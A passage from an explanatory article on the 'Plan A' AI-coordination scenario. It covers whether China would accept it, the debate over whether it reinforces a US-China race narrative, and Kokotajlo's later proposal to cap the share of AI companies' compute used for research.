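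The plan aims for AI of similar strength in several countries instead of a healthy American lead. Kokotajlo acknowledges that the United States would give up its lead in algorithms. In the story, it keeps some of its lead in computing power in return.

Plan A depends heavily on what Chinese leaders believe. Alexander writes that China would agree partly because it is losing and an enforced tie would suit it. But Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, thinks Chinese leaders currently expect to win in the long run. Mowshowitz reports an objection that China might accept equality in AI but would not sign a deal that kept America ahead, and America's advantage in computing power might make Plan A look like such a deal. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that the Chinese state is suited to independent audits or honest disclosure of military-related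 work. Plan A's authors give something like it only a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening.

Even a plan for avoiding a race can reinforce the race narrative. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who commented on drafts, objected that Plan A did this by treating the contest with China as the main obstacle to regulation. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, replied that people in Washington already talk that way. Mowshowitz agreed that a scenario that ignored the distrust between the United States and China would have convinced nobody. Kokotajlo has since moved towards Ngo's view. He told Lawfare that Ngo might be right, and told 80,000 Hours that the framing may concede too much, since many Americans want AI regulation whatever China does.

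Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to do the same. One of his tentative ideas is to make AI companies use 80 per cent of their computing power to serve customers and only 20 per cent for research and training. He guesses that this would slow progress by a quarter to a half. He expects it to slow China too, because Chinese labs borrow so much from American ones.

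Chinese officials would not have to take an American author's word for this kind of restraint, because American companies would have to give something up and the officials could see the effects. If Chinese labs depend on American progress as much as Kokotajlo thinks, the United States would also lose little of its lead by going first. It would lose more if those labs can now advance on their own, and Beijing would then have less reason to follow.
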